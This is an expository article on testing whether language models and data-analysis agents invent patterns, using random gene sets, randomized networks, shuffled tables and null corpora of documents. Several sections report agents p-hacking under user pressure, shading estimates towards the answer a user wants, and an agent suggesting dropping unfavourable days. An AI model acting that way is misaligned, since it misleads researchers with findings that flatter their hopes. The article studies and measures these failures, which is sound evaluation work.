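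Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, tested five models from 2023 on this task: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro, Mistral's Mixtral Instruct and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The prompt asked the model to analyze the genes, then name "the most prominent biological process performed by the system" and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the genes were not sufficiently related, the model had to give a score of zero and the name "System of unrelated proteins". This gave the model a clear way to report no pattern, although asking for the most prominent process still suggests that there is one.

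To compare models, Hu and colleagues took 100 gene sets from the Gene Ontology, each containing 3 to 100 genes from a single process. They then made two altered versions of each set. In the half-random (or "contaminated") version, half of the genes came from the original process and the rest were drawn at random from all the genes in the database. In the fully random version, all of the genes were drawn at random from the database. The fully random sets serve as null corpora, with genes in place of documents, and the half-random sets contain a planted signal.

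| Gene sets | GPT-4 | Enrichment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Medium or high confidence for 96% | Always found the right process |
| Half-random | Less confident than for real sets | Nearly always found a significant process |
| Random | Proposed a name for 13% | Found a significant process for 27% |

GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the random sets, a false alarm rate of 13%. The other four models were also allowed to decline, but they were falsely confident about random sets. In one example, GPT-4's confidence was 0.92 for the real set, 0.80 for the half-random one and zero for the random one, while Llama 2's was 0.87 for all three. As with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the random number series, a no-pattern option helps only if the model uses it well.

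GPT-3.5 named real gene sets about as well as GPT-4 did but was much worse at recognizing random ones. A researcher who compared the two models only on real sets would have chosen GPT-3.5, which is faster and cheaper.

GPT-4's confidence in real sets also overstates how often it found the right function. In a larger test with 1,000 real sets, 60% of its names were close matches, meaning they resembled the curators' name more than they resembled 95% of the other names in the database. Another 13% were broader, such as "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for a process that slows the breakdown of one type of fat. The remaining 27% were neither, though some may be valid alternatives, because the same genes can take part in several processes. Even so, 73% is a better estimate than 96% of how often GPT-4 found the right function, and it is still generous because it includes the broader names.

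### False alarms from a statistical test

Hu and colleagues set the enrichment test's threshold at 5% after correcting for the testing of many processes, so it should have given a significant result for at most about 5% of random sets, but it gave one for 27%. In the preprint, first posted in 2023 and revised in April 2024, they had used Enrichr instead of g:Profiler, and the figure was 15%. GPT-4 therefore had half as many false alarms as g:Profiler and about as many as Enrichr.

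An example in the preprint suggests how such false alarms arise. A cluster of 13 proteins shared one gene with a process called "negative regulation of lipoprotein lipase activity", and the software reported the match as significant. The published overlap score implies that the process has only five genes. If someone drew 13 genes at random from the roughly 20,000 in the human genome, the probability of including at least one of those five would be about

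13 × 5 / 20,000 ≈ 0.003.

That is rare for any one process, but the database has about 12,000 processes, and correcting for all of them would almost certainly have ruled out this match. The software may have corrected only for processes that shared a gene with the cluster, in which case it used the same data to choose the processes and to test them.

The half-random sets raise a different question. Hu and colleagues describe the enrichment test as less conservative than GPT-4 because it nearly always found a significant process in them. But in most of these sets it was right to do so. If ten of 20 genes belong to one small process, chance can't explain it, and a researcher would want to know. The best answer would name the process and add that it covers only half the genes. GPT-4's lower confidence goes some way towards this, since the prompt told it to consider what fraction of the genes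 took part. But wherever GPT-4 declined to name such a set, it probably missed a real pattern. (A later section uses similar mixtures with documents.)

### 300 sets from real experiments

Hu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 300 gene sets from experiments: 126 from drug treatments, 48 from viral infections and 126 from groups of proteins that interact in cancer. GPT-4 named 135 of them (45%) and declined to name the rest. The enrichment test found a significant process for 229.

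Nobody knows which of these sets really have a common function, so any false discovery rate has to be a guess. Suppose a share s of them are as coherent as sets from the Gene Ontology, which GPT-4 named about 96% of the time, and the rest are random. Then

0.96s + 0.13(1 − s) = 0.45,

which gives s ≈ 0.39. About 24 of GPT-4's 135 names, or 18%, would be for random sets. The same calculation for the enrichment test, with a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 27%, gives s ≈ 0.68. Both values of s can't be right, so the experimental sets probably don't divide neatly into coherent and random ones. Many may be mixtures, which the enrichment test tends to name and GPT-4 tends to doubt. If so, the half-random sets are the more realistic test, and a false alarm rate from fully random sets says little about how well a name fits a mixed one.

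Most names from either method fitted the sets loosely. Hu and colleagues scored each name by dividing the number of genes in the set that supported it by the total number of distinct genes in the set and the named process. Only 42 of GPT-4's names and 33 of the enrichment test's scored at least 10%, and only 21 and four, respectively, scored at least 20%. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because its supporting genes were those it cited in its own essay, whereas the enrichment test could count only genes already in the database.

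One cluster of 16 proteins shows how both methods can apply a theme too broadly. GPT-4 named it after the regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligases, which mark other proteins for destruction, and linked 12 of the proteins to this machinery. The other four, the WNK kinases, help regulate the movement of salts. GPT-4 wrote that they do not interact with the machinery directly, but suggested "a potential indirect link" because the machinery may affect their activity. Cells mark a great many proteins for destruction, so GPT-4 could have suggested the same link for almost any protein.

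The enrichment test's top match for the same cluster was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion". Three of the five genes recorded for that process were in the cluster. The probability that 16 random genes would include three of those five is about one in 200 million, so the overlap was not due to chance. But the cluster as a whole has little to do with pancreatic juice.

### True sentences about unrelated genes

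Four scientists checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's essays on 20 of the experimental sets. They found evidence for every fact in 354 of them (88%). Of the other 49 sentences, 15 gave a gene the wrong function and 34 were speculation. For example, GPT-4 wrote that renin, which helps control blood pressure, "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes" (the movement of material around the cell in small sacs). A separate GPT-4 program added references to the sentences and was less reliable. In 106 of 489 cases (22%), the title and abstract of the cited paper did not clearly support the sentence.

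The 88% figure is good evidence that GPT-4 knew what individual genes do, but weak evidence that its names for the gene sets were right. Most of the sentences could also be true in an essay about a random set, since a gene has the same function whichever set it is in. Hu and colleagues checked only essays about experimental sets. Checking the essays for the 13 random sets that GPT-4 named would have been more informative. If 88% of the sentences in those essays were also true, checking sentences could not distinguish a spurious name from a real one.

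### Checking the names against databases

Later systems check the model's answer automatically. In *GeneAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a program in which GPT-4 first names a gene set using Hu and colleagues' prompt. The program then breaks the answer into claims (for example, that six particular genes take part in one signalling process) and looks the genes up in 18 databases. It classifies each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and GPT-4 revises the name and analysis accordingly.

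GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims about 1,106 gene sets. It found support for 84% of the claims, refuted 8%, and reached no clear verdict on most of the rest. People reviewed its verdicts on 132 claims and agreed with 92%. But the names improved only slightly. Their average similarity to the curators' names rose from 0.69 to 0.71 on Gene Ontology sets and from 0.71 to 0.76 on protein clusters.

All 1,106 sets had a known function, so these results can't show whether GeneAgent would decline to name a random one. It might not, because it checks names mainly with Enrichr and g:Profiler, the same tools that found significant processes in 15% and 27% of Hu and colleagues' random sets. If GPT-4 revises a name to agree with their top results, GeneAgent could report a chance overlap as a verified function. Wang and colleagues also report that GeneAgent sometimes endorsed a wrong name because it consulted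 an unsuitable database.

A second system from the same laboratory runs statistical tests before using a language model. Wang, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Contextual Gene Set Analysis Using Large Language Models*, divide a long list of genes into clusters and run an enrichment test on each with a stricter threshold of 0.001. GPT-4o then chooses and summarizes the significant processes relevant to the study. On 102 lists averaging 914 genes, the system reported 14 processes per list, compared with 683 for g:Profiler. Two experts found that 83% of the reported processes were related to functions already known for those lists.

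This order leaves the model less room to invent a process, because the model starts from processes that passed a test. But the prompt also tells the model which disease the genes came from and what the study is about, so it may choose whatever the researcher expects to see. A simple check would be to give the system random genes and say they came from a melanoma.

Another safeguard would be to check the name without showing the model the original genes. In *Enhancing gene set overrepresentation analysis with large language models*, a model receives only the description of a process and lists the genes that belong to it. A significance test then compares that list with the curators' version. A researcher could do the same with a name GPT-4 had proposed, by asking in a new conversation which genes belong to that process and counting how many are in the original set. The model could not then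 stretch the process to fit the genes, although the name itself would still be based on them.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the random-set test on newer models, even though Hu and colleagues' code and data are public. *Gene-R1* (2025) compared GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini at naming gene sets, but it scored the names against known functions. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 choose genes from a table of results and checked whether every chosen gene was in the table. This tests for fabricated genes, but a model could pass and still claim a common function for genes that share none.

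### Labels for features inside a network

Researchers who study how neural networks work face a similar naming problem. Sparse autoencoders, which Mai and colleagues used on three small models, can split a network's activity into tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model do it:

1. A program runs a large amount of text through the network and collects snippets that activate a feature strongly.
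2. A language model reads the snippets, with the activating words marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A model judge receives the description and a new batch of snippets. In some, the marked words did activate the feature, and in others they did not. The judge has to say which are which.

The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked snippet above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1. Unlike most tests of themes or cluster labels, this one measures whether the judge can use the description to predict which snippets are marked correctly.

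Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the procedure to untrained and randomized networks. They started with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the original embeddings, which give the list of numbers that represents each token when it enters the network. The third version was the network before training.

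A noise control used the trained network but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the embedding of "record" in one sentence was unrelated to its embedding in the next.

Heap and colleagues scored the labels of 100 features for each network and layer they tested. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomized networks scored lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of single-layer networks had also found a clear difference. The overlap is therefore a problem mainly in larger networks, which people most want to understand.

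The table gives some of their examples from the largest model, with the labels shortened.

| Network | What activated the feature | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Mostly house numbers in European addresses | Numbers used as identifiers in formal documents | 0.96 |
| Trained | The word "black", as in Black Panthers | The colour black, often describing a product | 0.99 |
| Randomized | The word "record" | Documents, data or achievements | 0.97 |
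| Randomized | The word "hand", often in "on the other hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.92 |
| Noise control | Nothing obvious | Various words with no prominent pattern | 0.50 |

A network with random weights can respond to a single word, such as "record", because the word enters as the same list of numbers each time and the same weights transform it. The surrounding words change the result somewhat, but enough of the original survives for the autoencoder to find it. The noise control removes this consistency, and the scores fall to chance. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve the structure of their input or also strengthen it.

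The scoring handled the noise control well. One label was almost an admission that there was nothing to find, and others listed "prepositions, articles, and verb forms", which occur in almost any English text. A label like that fits the correctly and incorrectly marked snippets equally well, so the judge can't use it to tell them apart. The same test might expose trivially true themes in documents, if a judge had to use the theme to tell documents in the collection from similar ones outside it.

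The scoring was much worse at catching labels that misinterpreted a real regularity. In three of the five snippets printed for the "hand" feature, the word was part of the phrase "on the other hand", which has nothing to do with body parts. But a judge looking for hands will still pick out the word "hand", so the label scored 0.92.

### Invented patterns and misread ones

A language model can report a pattern that does not exist, or a real pattern that people then misinterpret. If GPT-4 names a function for random genes, it has invented the pattern, because the genes do not share that function. If a language model writes that a feature of a randomized network responds to the word "record", the pattern is real and the label may be accurate. But a high score for that label is not evidence that the network has learned the concept of a record, since the network has learned nothing.

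The labels in Heap and colleagues' experiment may be accurate, because a random network does pass on information about words and the autoencoder may be capturing it faithfully. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that a feature came from training, not that features of trained networks are meaningless. Their tests covered a single family of networks, and one model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and judged all the labels. A newer model would probably avoid the mistake about hands, but that would, if anything, raise the scores for randomized networks.

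The trained and randomized networks did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different words while still having accurate labels. In the randomized networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The spread is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, since the noise control had the widest spread of all, but the randomized networks rarely produced features with both a wide spread and a high score.

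Checking held-out documents can reveal that a pattern was invented, but it tends to confirm a real pattern that someone has misread. Suppose the water company collected another year of reports and found that staff really did record more pump faults on delivery days, but only because the lorry driver is the only person who visits most stations and faults on other days go unnoticed until the next visit. Every new batch of reports would confirm the link, even though deliveries don't disrupt the pumps. Similarly, the overlap with pancreatic juice was too strong to be chance but explained the cluster poorly.

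The two errors therefore need different controls. A control for an invented pattern should remove the regularity, as the random gene sets and the noise control did. If the pattern is real but may be misread, the control should keep the regularity and remove its supposed cause. Randomizing the weights did this by keeping the words and removing the training. The water company could do the same by sending an inspector to the stations on days with no delivery. If the inspector found just as many faults, the deliveries would not be the cause.

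## Data-analysis agents given shuffled tables

An easy way to remove the patterns from a table is to shuffle each column separately. Every value stays in its column, but the values in a row no longer belong together. In a table of footballers, one player's skin tone would appear beside another player's red cards. Any link an analyst then reports between the two comes from chance or error.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) used shuffled tables to test a data-analysis agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since replaced. It received 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether players with dark skin are more likely to get red cards. It answered each question 100 times from the real data and 100 times from shuffled data,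 on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Its instructions were to answer no if it found no consistent statistical evidence.

The agent mostly recognized the shuffled data as noise, giving average answers that ranged from 7 to 32. On the real data, it leaned towards yes for six questions, but its answers to one of them were too unstable to trust.

### Two checks on the answers

Every run also included one of five changes that should make no difference to a competent analyst. Rewolinski and colleagues added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1", swapped the names among the columns, or began the question by stating a strong belief that the answer was yes or that it was no. Swapping the names seems the most likely to make a difference, because the agent then had to trust separate descriptions of the data over the column names.

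The "Yes check" tests whether the average answer on the real data is above 50. A program draws 100 answers at random from the 100 real ones, with repeats allowed, and calculates their average. It does this 10,000 times, and the dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or below. The check measures how consistently the agent answers yes, not how strong the evidence is, so an average answer of 51 would pass with enough runs.

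The "Overlap check" compares the answers on real and shuffled data. The program draws a smooth curve through each set of scores, with an area of one under each curve, and measures the area that the two share:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of zero means that the two sets of scores are completely separate, and an overlap of one means that they are identical. If a score is equally likely to come from real or shuffled data, the best possible guesser would identify its source with probability 1 − overlap/2. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2, which means the guesser would be right more than 90% of the time.

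| Question | Average answer, shuffled | Average answer, real | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 |
| Do darker-skinned players get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 |
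| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkeys? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 |
| Do people take less care over hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 |
| Does a simplified web page help dyslexic readers? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Does children's copying vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 |

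The first five datasets passed both checks and the last five failed both. The schools dataset passed the Yes check but failed the Overlap check, and Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that its positive answer may not be grounded in the data. That seems a little harsh, because the agent's average answers on real and shuffled data were 39 points apart for schools and only 24 for mortgages, which passed. The schools dataset failed largely because the answers on the real data varied so much that the low ones resembled answers on shuffled data. This is better evidence that the agent's answer was unstable than that the agent tends to say yes.

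A single run would not have shown this instability. For each of the 11 questions, at least one run on the real data answered yes. Most verdicts settled within five to ten runs, but the verdict on schools usually differed from the final one when it was based on fewer than about 50 runs.

A dataset can fail both checks and still contain a pattern. The monkey data come from a 2008 paper whose title reports that location outweighed the advantage of greater numbers, so the agent's average of 30 may mean that it missed a real pattern.

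Rewolinski and colleagues also don't report how often the agent scored shuffled data above 50, which would be its false alarm rate. Their averages and standard deviations do set a limit, however. If the average m is below 50 and the standard deviation is s, then

share above 50 ≤ s² / (s² + (50 − m)²).

At most about 4% of the scores could have been above 50 for the data on teachers, red cards, monkeys, hurricanes and web pages. For the data on affairs and children's copying, the scores varied so widely that up to about half could have been above 50.

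### Why the agent found patterns in noise

Most of the false positives had one or both of two causes. The first was misreading p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relation, so a high p-value means there is little evidence of a relation. In one shuffled version of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of those with children had had an affair, with a p-value of 0.78. The agent still gave a score of 80 and wrote that the data "provide evidence" for the link.

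The agent also tried several tests and relied on the most favourable. On shuffled chimpanzee data, it found no significant effect of age or help, but a p-value of 0.012 for sex. A second kind of regression found no effect of anything. The agent reported all of this and still answered with a "weak yes" of 60. If each of three independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

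1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Confidence estimates were little help in spotting unstable answers. A second copy of the agent reviewed each finished analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Rewolinski and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of the other runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis.

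### Adding a signal in steps

Shuffled data can show false alarms but not whether the agent would notice a weak pattern. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore planted signals of known strength. They fitted a regression to each dataset, kept its predictions as the signal, and added random noise with standard deviation

σ = √(Var(signal) × (1 − v) / v),

where v is the share of the total variation that the signal explains. At v = 10%, for example, the noise has nine times the variance of the signal.

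With no signal, all 11 datasets failed both checks. As the signal increased to 1% and then 10%, the answers generally became more positive and overlapped less with the answers on noise. The exceptions were the affairs and web pages datasets. Their questions named a direction and the signal ran the other way, so the scores correctly fell.

In a large dataset, a real relation may be statistically significant even if it explains only 1% of the variation, which can be too little to matter. When Rewolinski and colleagues used a 1% signal as the comparison instead of pure noise, the red-card and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks. A school deciding whether to hire more teachers would probably want this stricter comparison.

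### Requests for a particular answer

Telling an agent what the user believes seems to have little effect. The type of harmless change, including the two leading statements, explained only about 2.5% of the variation in Rewolinski's scores. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also found only a modest difference between AI analysts told that a hypothesis was plausible and those told it was implausible.

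Telling agents to search for support had a much larger effect. Bertran and colleagues collected almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets by four models. In their strongest prompt, they encouraged the models to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis (p-hacking). The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this prompt than with one in which they called the hypothesis implausible. A model judge rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest prompt as unsound, but support also rose among the runs it approved.

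Users can change the result just by saying what they want to show. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. Prices at the merged hospitals gradually rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and didn't change in the other three. Fourteen models received the data with one of three requests: to determine the effect of the mergers, to show that hospitals raise prices after merging, or to show that they do not. The study collected 2,160 responses, including those to a version that relabelled the hospitals as shops.

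Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 estimated much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. When asked to show a rise, the better models generally gave higher estimates. Allen and Peterson conclude that the most accurate models were often the easiest to sway, perhaps because a model that can analyse the data in more ways has more ways to reach the answer the user wants.

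The evidence that models were swayed is stronger than the evidence that accuracy made them easier to sway. For each department, Allen and Peterson measured how far a model was swayed by dividing the change in its estimate by its estimate after the neutral request. In the three departments with no price rise, an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero. A drop from 0.2% to 0.1% would count as much as a drop from 8% to 4%, which could make accurate models look easier to sway than they are. The simulation also contained a real price rise, so a model that wrongly reported none had missed a real pattern rather than found a false one.

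In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested how two coding agents responded to requests for patterns that were weak or absent. The agents analysed four published political science datasets with results at or near zero, under increasing pressure from the user. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the user described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they systematically tried many versions of the analysis. Results became more inflated where the research design left more choices open.

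Similar requests come up in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff compare versions of a product. Some users asked it for any seven-day period with a significant result, or for a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In some sessions, the agent itself suggested dropping unfavourable days. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches.

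The newest models still report false patterns when a user asks for a finding. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time, compared with 5% for a single honest test. The best of k independent tests would be significant with probability 1 − 0.95^k, so these rates match choosing the best of about 15 and 41 tests respectively. The request presupposes that there is a finding, as the first prompt did in the number-series experiment, and a neutral question would probably produce fewer false alarms.

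Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that works because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If the agent chooses that analysis twice as often when the result looks favourable as it does overall, the analysis's p-value should be about twice as large. In simulations, this correction brought the false alarm rate close to 5%.

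### Tests that count the failures

Another remedy is to make every failed test count against the hypothesis. POPPER, a system that Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their ideas. It works through a hypothesis in rounds:

1. A design agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true. It sees descriptions of the available data and the results of earlier rounds, but not the data itself.
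2. A second model rejects the test if it isn't relevant enough to the hypothesis.
3. An execution agent runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. The program converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
5. If the total reaches a fixed threshold, the program accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit.

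The formula for the e-value is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

If there is no real relation, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the average e-value is

∫ κ × p^(κ − 1) dp = 1, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

The process is like gambling with fair bets. A gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on one fair bet after another will still have £1 on average, whenever they stop, so the chance of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten. Similarly, a threshold of 10 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 10%, no matter how the agent chooses its next test or when it stops.

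Huang and colleagues give the example hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The published totals fit κ = 0.5.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does the gene's activity rise and fall with that of the pathway across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
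| 3 | Do variants that change the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Do rare variants of the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

After two rounds, an agent that reported only its best result could have claimed p < 0.01. POPPER's total was then 2.7, because the failed first test had halved it.

Huang and colleagues measured false alarms by shuffling the columns of their datasets, as Rewolinski and colleagues did. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long outdated, and set a target false alarm rate of 10%. One set of hypotheses came from published findings in six fields, and another concerned genes that might regulate interleukin-2.

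| Method | False alarms, published findings | Hits, published findings | False alarms, genes | Hits, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 64% | 8% | 58% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13% | 61% | 34% | 90% |
| POPPER with a standard way of combining p-values | 31% | 74% | 26% | 80% |
| OpenAI's o1 writing its own analysis | 25% | 42% | 1% | 25% |

POPPER kept its false-alarm rate close to the target and found most of the real relations. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who tried the gene task had rates of hits and false alarms similar to POPPER's, although the group was too small to reveal a modest difference. POPPER was almost ten times faster than they were.

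The guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant, which can't be ensured mathematically. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-alarm rate rose to 23% on the published findings and 78% on the genes. Huang and colleagues examined POPPER's failures and found that the most common cause was a misread p-value (36%). The same mistake led GPT-5.2-Codex to report patterns in noise.

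The guarantee also requires every relation POPPER tests for to be absent if the main hypothesis is false. The second test in the ZAP70 example probably breaks this requirement. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active mainly in certain immune cells, so their activity would rise and fall together across tissues even if neither regulated the other. Shuffling the columns removes this correlation too, so the measured false alarm rate doesn't include this kind of error.

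Choosing a suitable statistical test is also hard. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 questions with real data from economics, biology and medicine, in which the agent has to choose the test itself. In one task, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in tumour data but still used a method that is sensitive to them, and so reported a link that a more robust test didn't support. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 93% of the easier tasks and 58% of the harder ones, where the only choice was whether to report a significant result. Fisher-R1, a much smaller model that Miao and colleagues trained on simulated data with known answers, reached 66% on the harder tasks. P-Bench doesn't test agents searching through many hypotheses, so the errors it measures are in addition to those from selective reporting.

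### What carries over to documents

The comparison between real and patternless material would work for documents too. A model could score from 0 to 100 whether a set of complaints links delays to one region, and a researcher could compute how much its scores for sets with that link overlap with its scores for sets without it. POPPER's order of work also applies to documents. Before anyone opens the held-out documents, the model would have to state what they should contain if its theme is real, and each failed prediction would count against the theme.

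Shuffling is harder to transfer to documents. A shuffled column still contains plausible ages or numbers of red cards, but shuffled prose may become visibly incoherent. A model might then report no theme because the text is garbled, which would make its false alarm rate look too low. Tables have a milder form of this problem. The data on affairs include age and years of marriage, so shuffling each separately could produce a 25-year-old who has been married for 15 years. Shuffling only the column for affairs would avoid that. Text needs other methods, which the next section describes.

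Some ordinary text lacks a particular pattern even without shuffling. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models to find AI-written reviews among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They also used food diaries in which people were no more likely to eat less on the second of two days than on the first. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In about 73% of cases where a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model released.

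Repeating a synthesis on another model is therefore an easy check, though probably a weaker one than that figure suggests. For the diaries, a false result meant choosing the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases. Tossing a coin for each case would do that about 31% of the time, so some of the false results were probably luck and unlikely to recur on any model.

The biggest difference is that Rewolinski's agent had to answer yes or no about a relation that someone else had named. It usually rejected noise. Asking for the main themes in 200 interviews is closer to asking for one compelling finding. A theme also has no p-value until someone counts how often it appears and works out how high that count would be by chance.

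## How to measure false patterns in document synthesis

Exchanging one detail between documents shows how often a theme would turn up by chance. Swapping suppliers' names between repair reports, for example, removes any link between a supplier and a type of fault, but every report still makes sense. No published benchmark seems to use such null corpora to test how models synthesize documents. The test proposed below combines existing methods, and nobody has run it yet.

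The basic idea is older than language models. In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed showing data analysts a series of plots made from shuffled data and counting how often they reported a pattern. They called this the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. Analysts can report any feature, so the count covers every kind of false discovery without anyone listing them beforehand. Buja and colleagues recommend inserting the real plot at random, because analysts who know that none of the plots show real data may become complacent.

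### Forty reports and one supplier

Suppose the water company has 40 pumping stations and one repair report from each. Each station buys its spare parts from a single firm, and 12 of them buy from a firm called Harrow. Twelve of the reports describe a split seal, and the rest describe other faults. The test checks whether a model reports a link between Harrow and split seals when one exists, and whether it also reports a link when none exists.

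A program plants the signal by assigning Harrow to 0, 3, 6 or 12 of the split-seal reports. It then assigns the remaining supplier names at random, while keeping Harrow's total at 12 of the 40 reports.

To turn any of these collections into a null corpus, the program randomly shuffles all the supplier names among the reports. One report might begin, "A seal split at Station 9 and water covered the floor. Harrow supplies this station." After the shuffle, the supplier might be Barlow. The report is just as readable and each name is just as common as before, so neither garbled text nor an unusually frequent name distinguishes the null corpus from the original.

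Some split-seal reports will still name Harrow by chance, 3.6 of them on average (12 × 12/40). The probability that exactly x of them do is

P(x) = C(12, x) × C(28, 12 − x) / C(40, 12).

The probabilities from six to 12 add up to 7.8%. This is the false alarm rate for a reader who counts perfectly and reports the link whenever at least six split-seal reports name Harrow. The table shows how often this reader would report the link at each strength of the link.

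| Split-seal reports assigned to Harrow | Average number naming Harrow after the random deal | How often the perfect counter reports a link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 38% |
| 6 | 7.1 | 100% |
| 12 | 12 | 100% |

These figures are a fair standard for judging a model. Three planted reports are a weak signal, and a model that detected the link much more than 38% of the time would almost certainly have a false alarm rate above 8%. About one null corpus in 12 will contain six or more matches by luck. Reporting the link in one of those corpora is a reasonable reading of the evidence, so it makes sense to score those corpora separately.

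The perfect counter checked only one pair of details, Harrow and split seals, chosen in advance. A model that answers an open question can choose among many pairs, so it needs stronger evidence. About eight in every 100 pairs of details as common as these two would reach six matches by chance. The program can also assign the weather, repair crew and time of day at random and record each report's contents in a table, so that the model's other claims can be checked.

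When the program exchanges supplier names, it must also move any part number or depot address that identifies the old supplier. If some firms serve only the coast, the program should exchange names only among coastal stations, or it will also destroy the link between supplier and region. The supplier and fault used for the signal should change from one collection to the next, in case one name is memorable.

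A language model would probably write the reports, and mistakes at that stage can look like findings later. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an experiment in which model judges had to choose between correct and hallucinated answers. Truncated test items made one judge's accuracy appear to fall by 32 percentage points in Turkish but not in English. This false effect persisted when the number of test items rose from 50 to 500, and a further controlled experiment seemed to confirm it. Reading a random sample of the reports before running any model would be an easy precaution.

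### Why unrelated documents make a poor null

Documents on unrelated subjects can still share real patterns, which makes it hard to count false ones. For example, 40 newspaper articles from the same year, on subjects from fishing quotas to dentistry, share a genre and a period. Many will mention rising costs, quote an official who promises a review, and end with somebody's worry about the future. A model that reports "institutions under pressure to adapt" would be correct but unhelpful. Counting that answer as false would inflate the false-alarm rate, and excusing it would require someone to judge every theme the model wrote.

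Unrelated documents can also make the test too easy. In earlier experiments, most models declined to answer when all the relevant documents were missing, but they often wrote summaries when the text was close to the subject. Repair reports with the supplier names swapped stay close to the subject. They still contain real patterns, such as pumps failing, but any link between supplier and fault is due to chance.

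### Questions and rules fixed in advance

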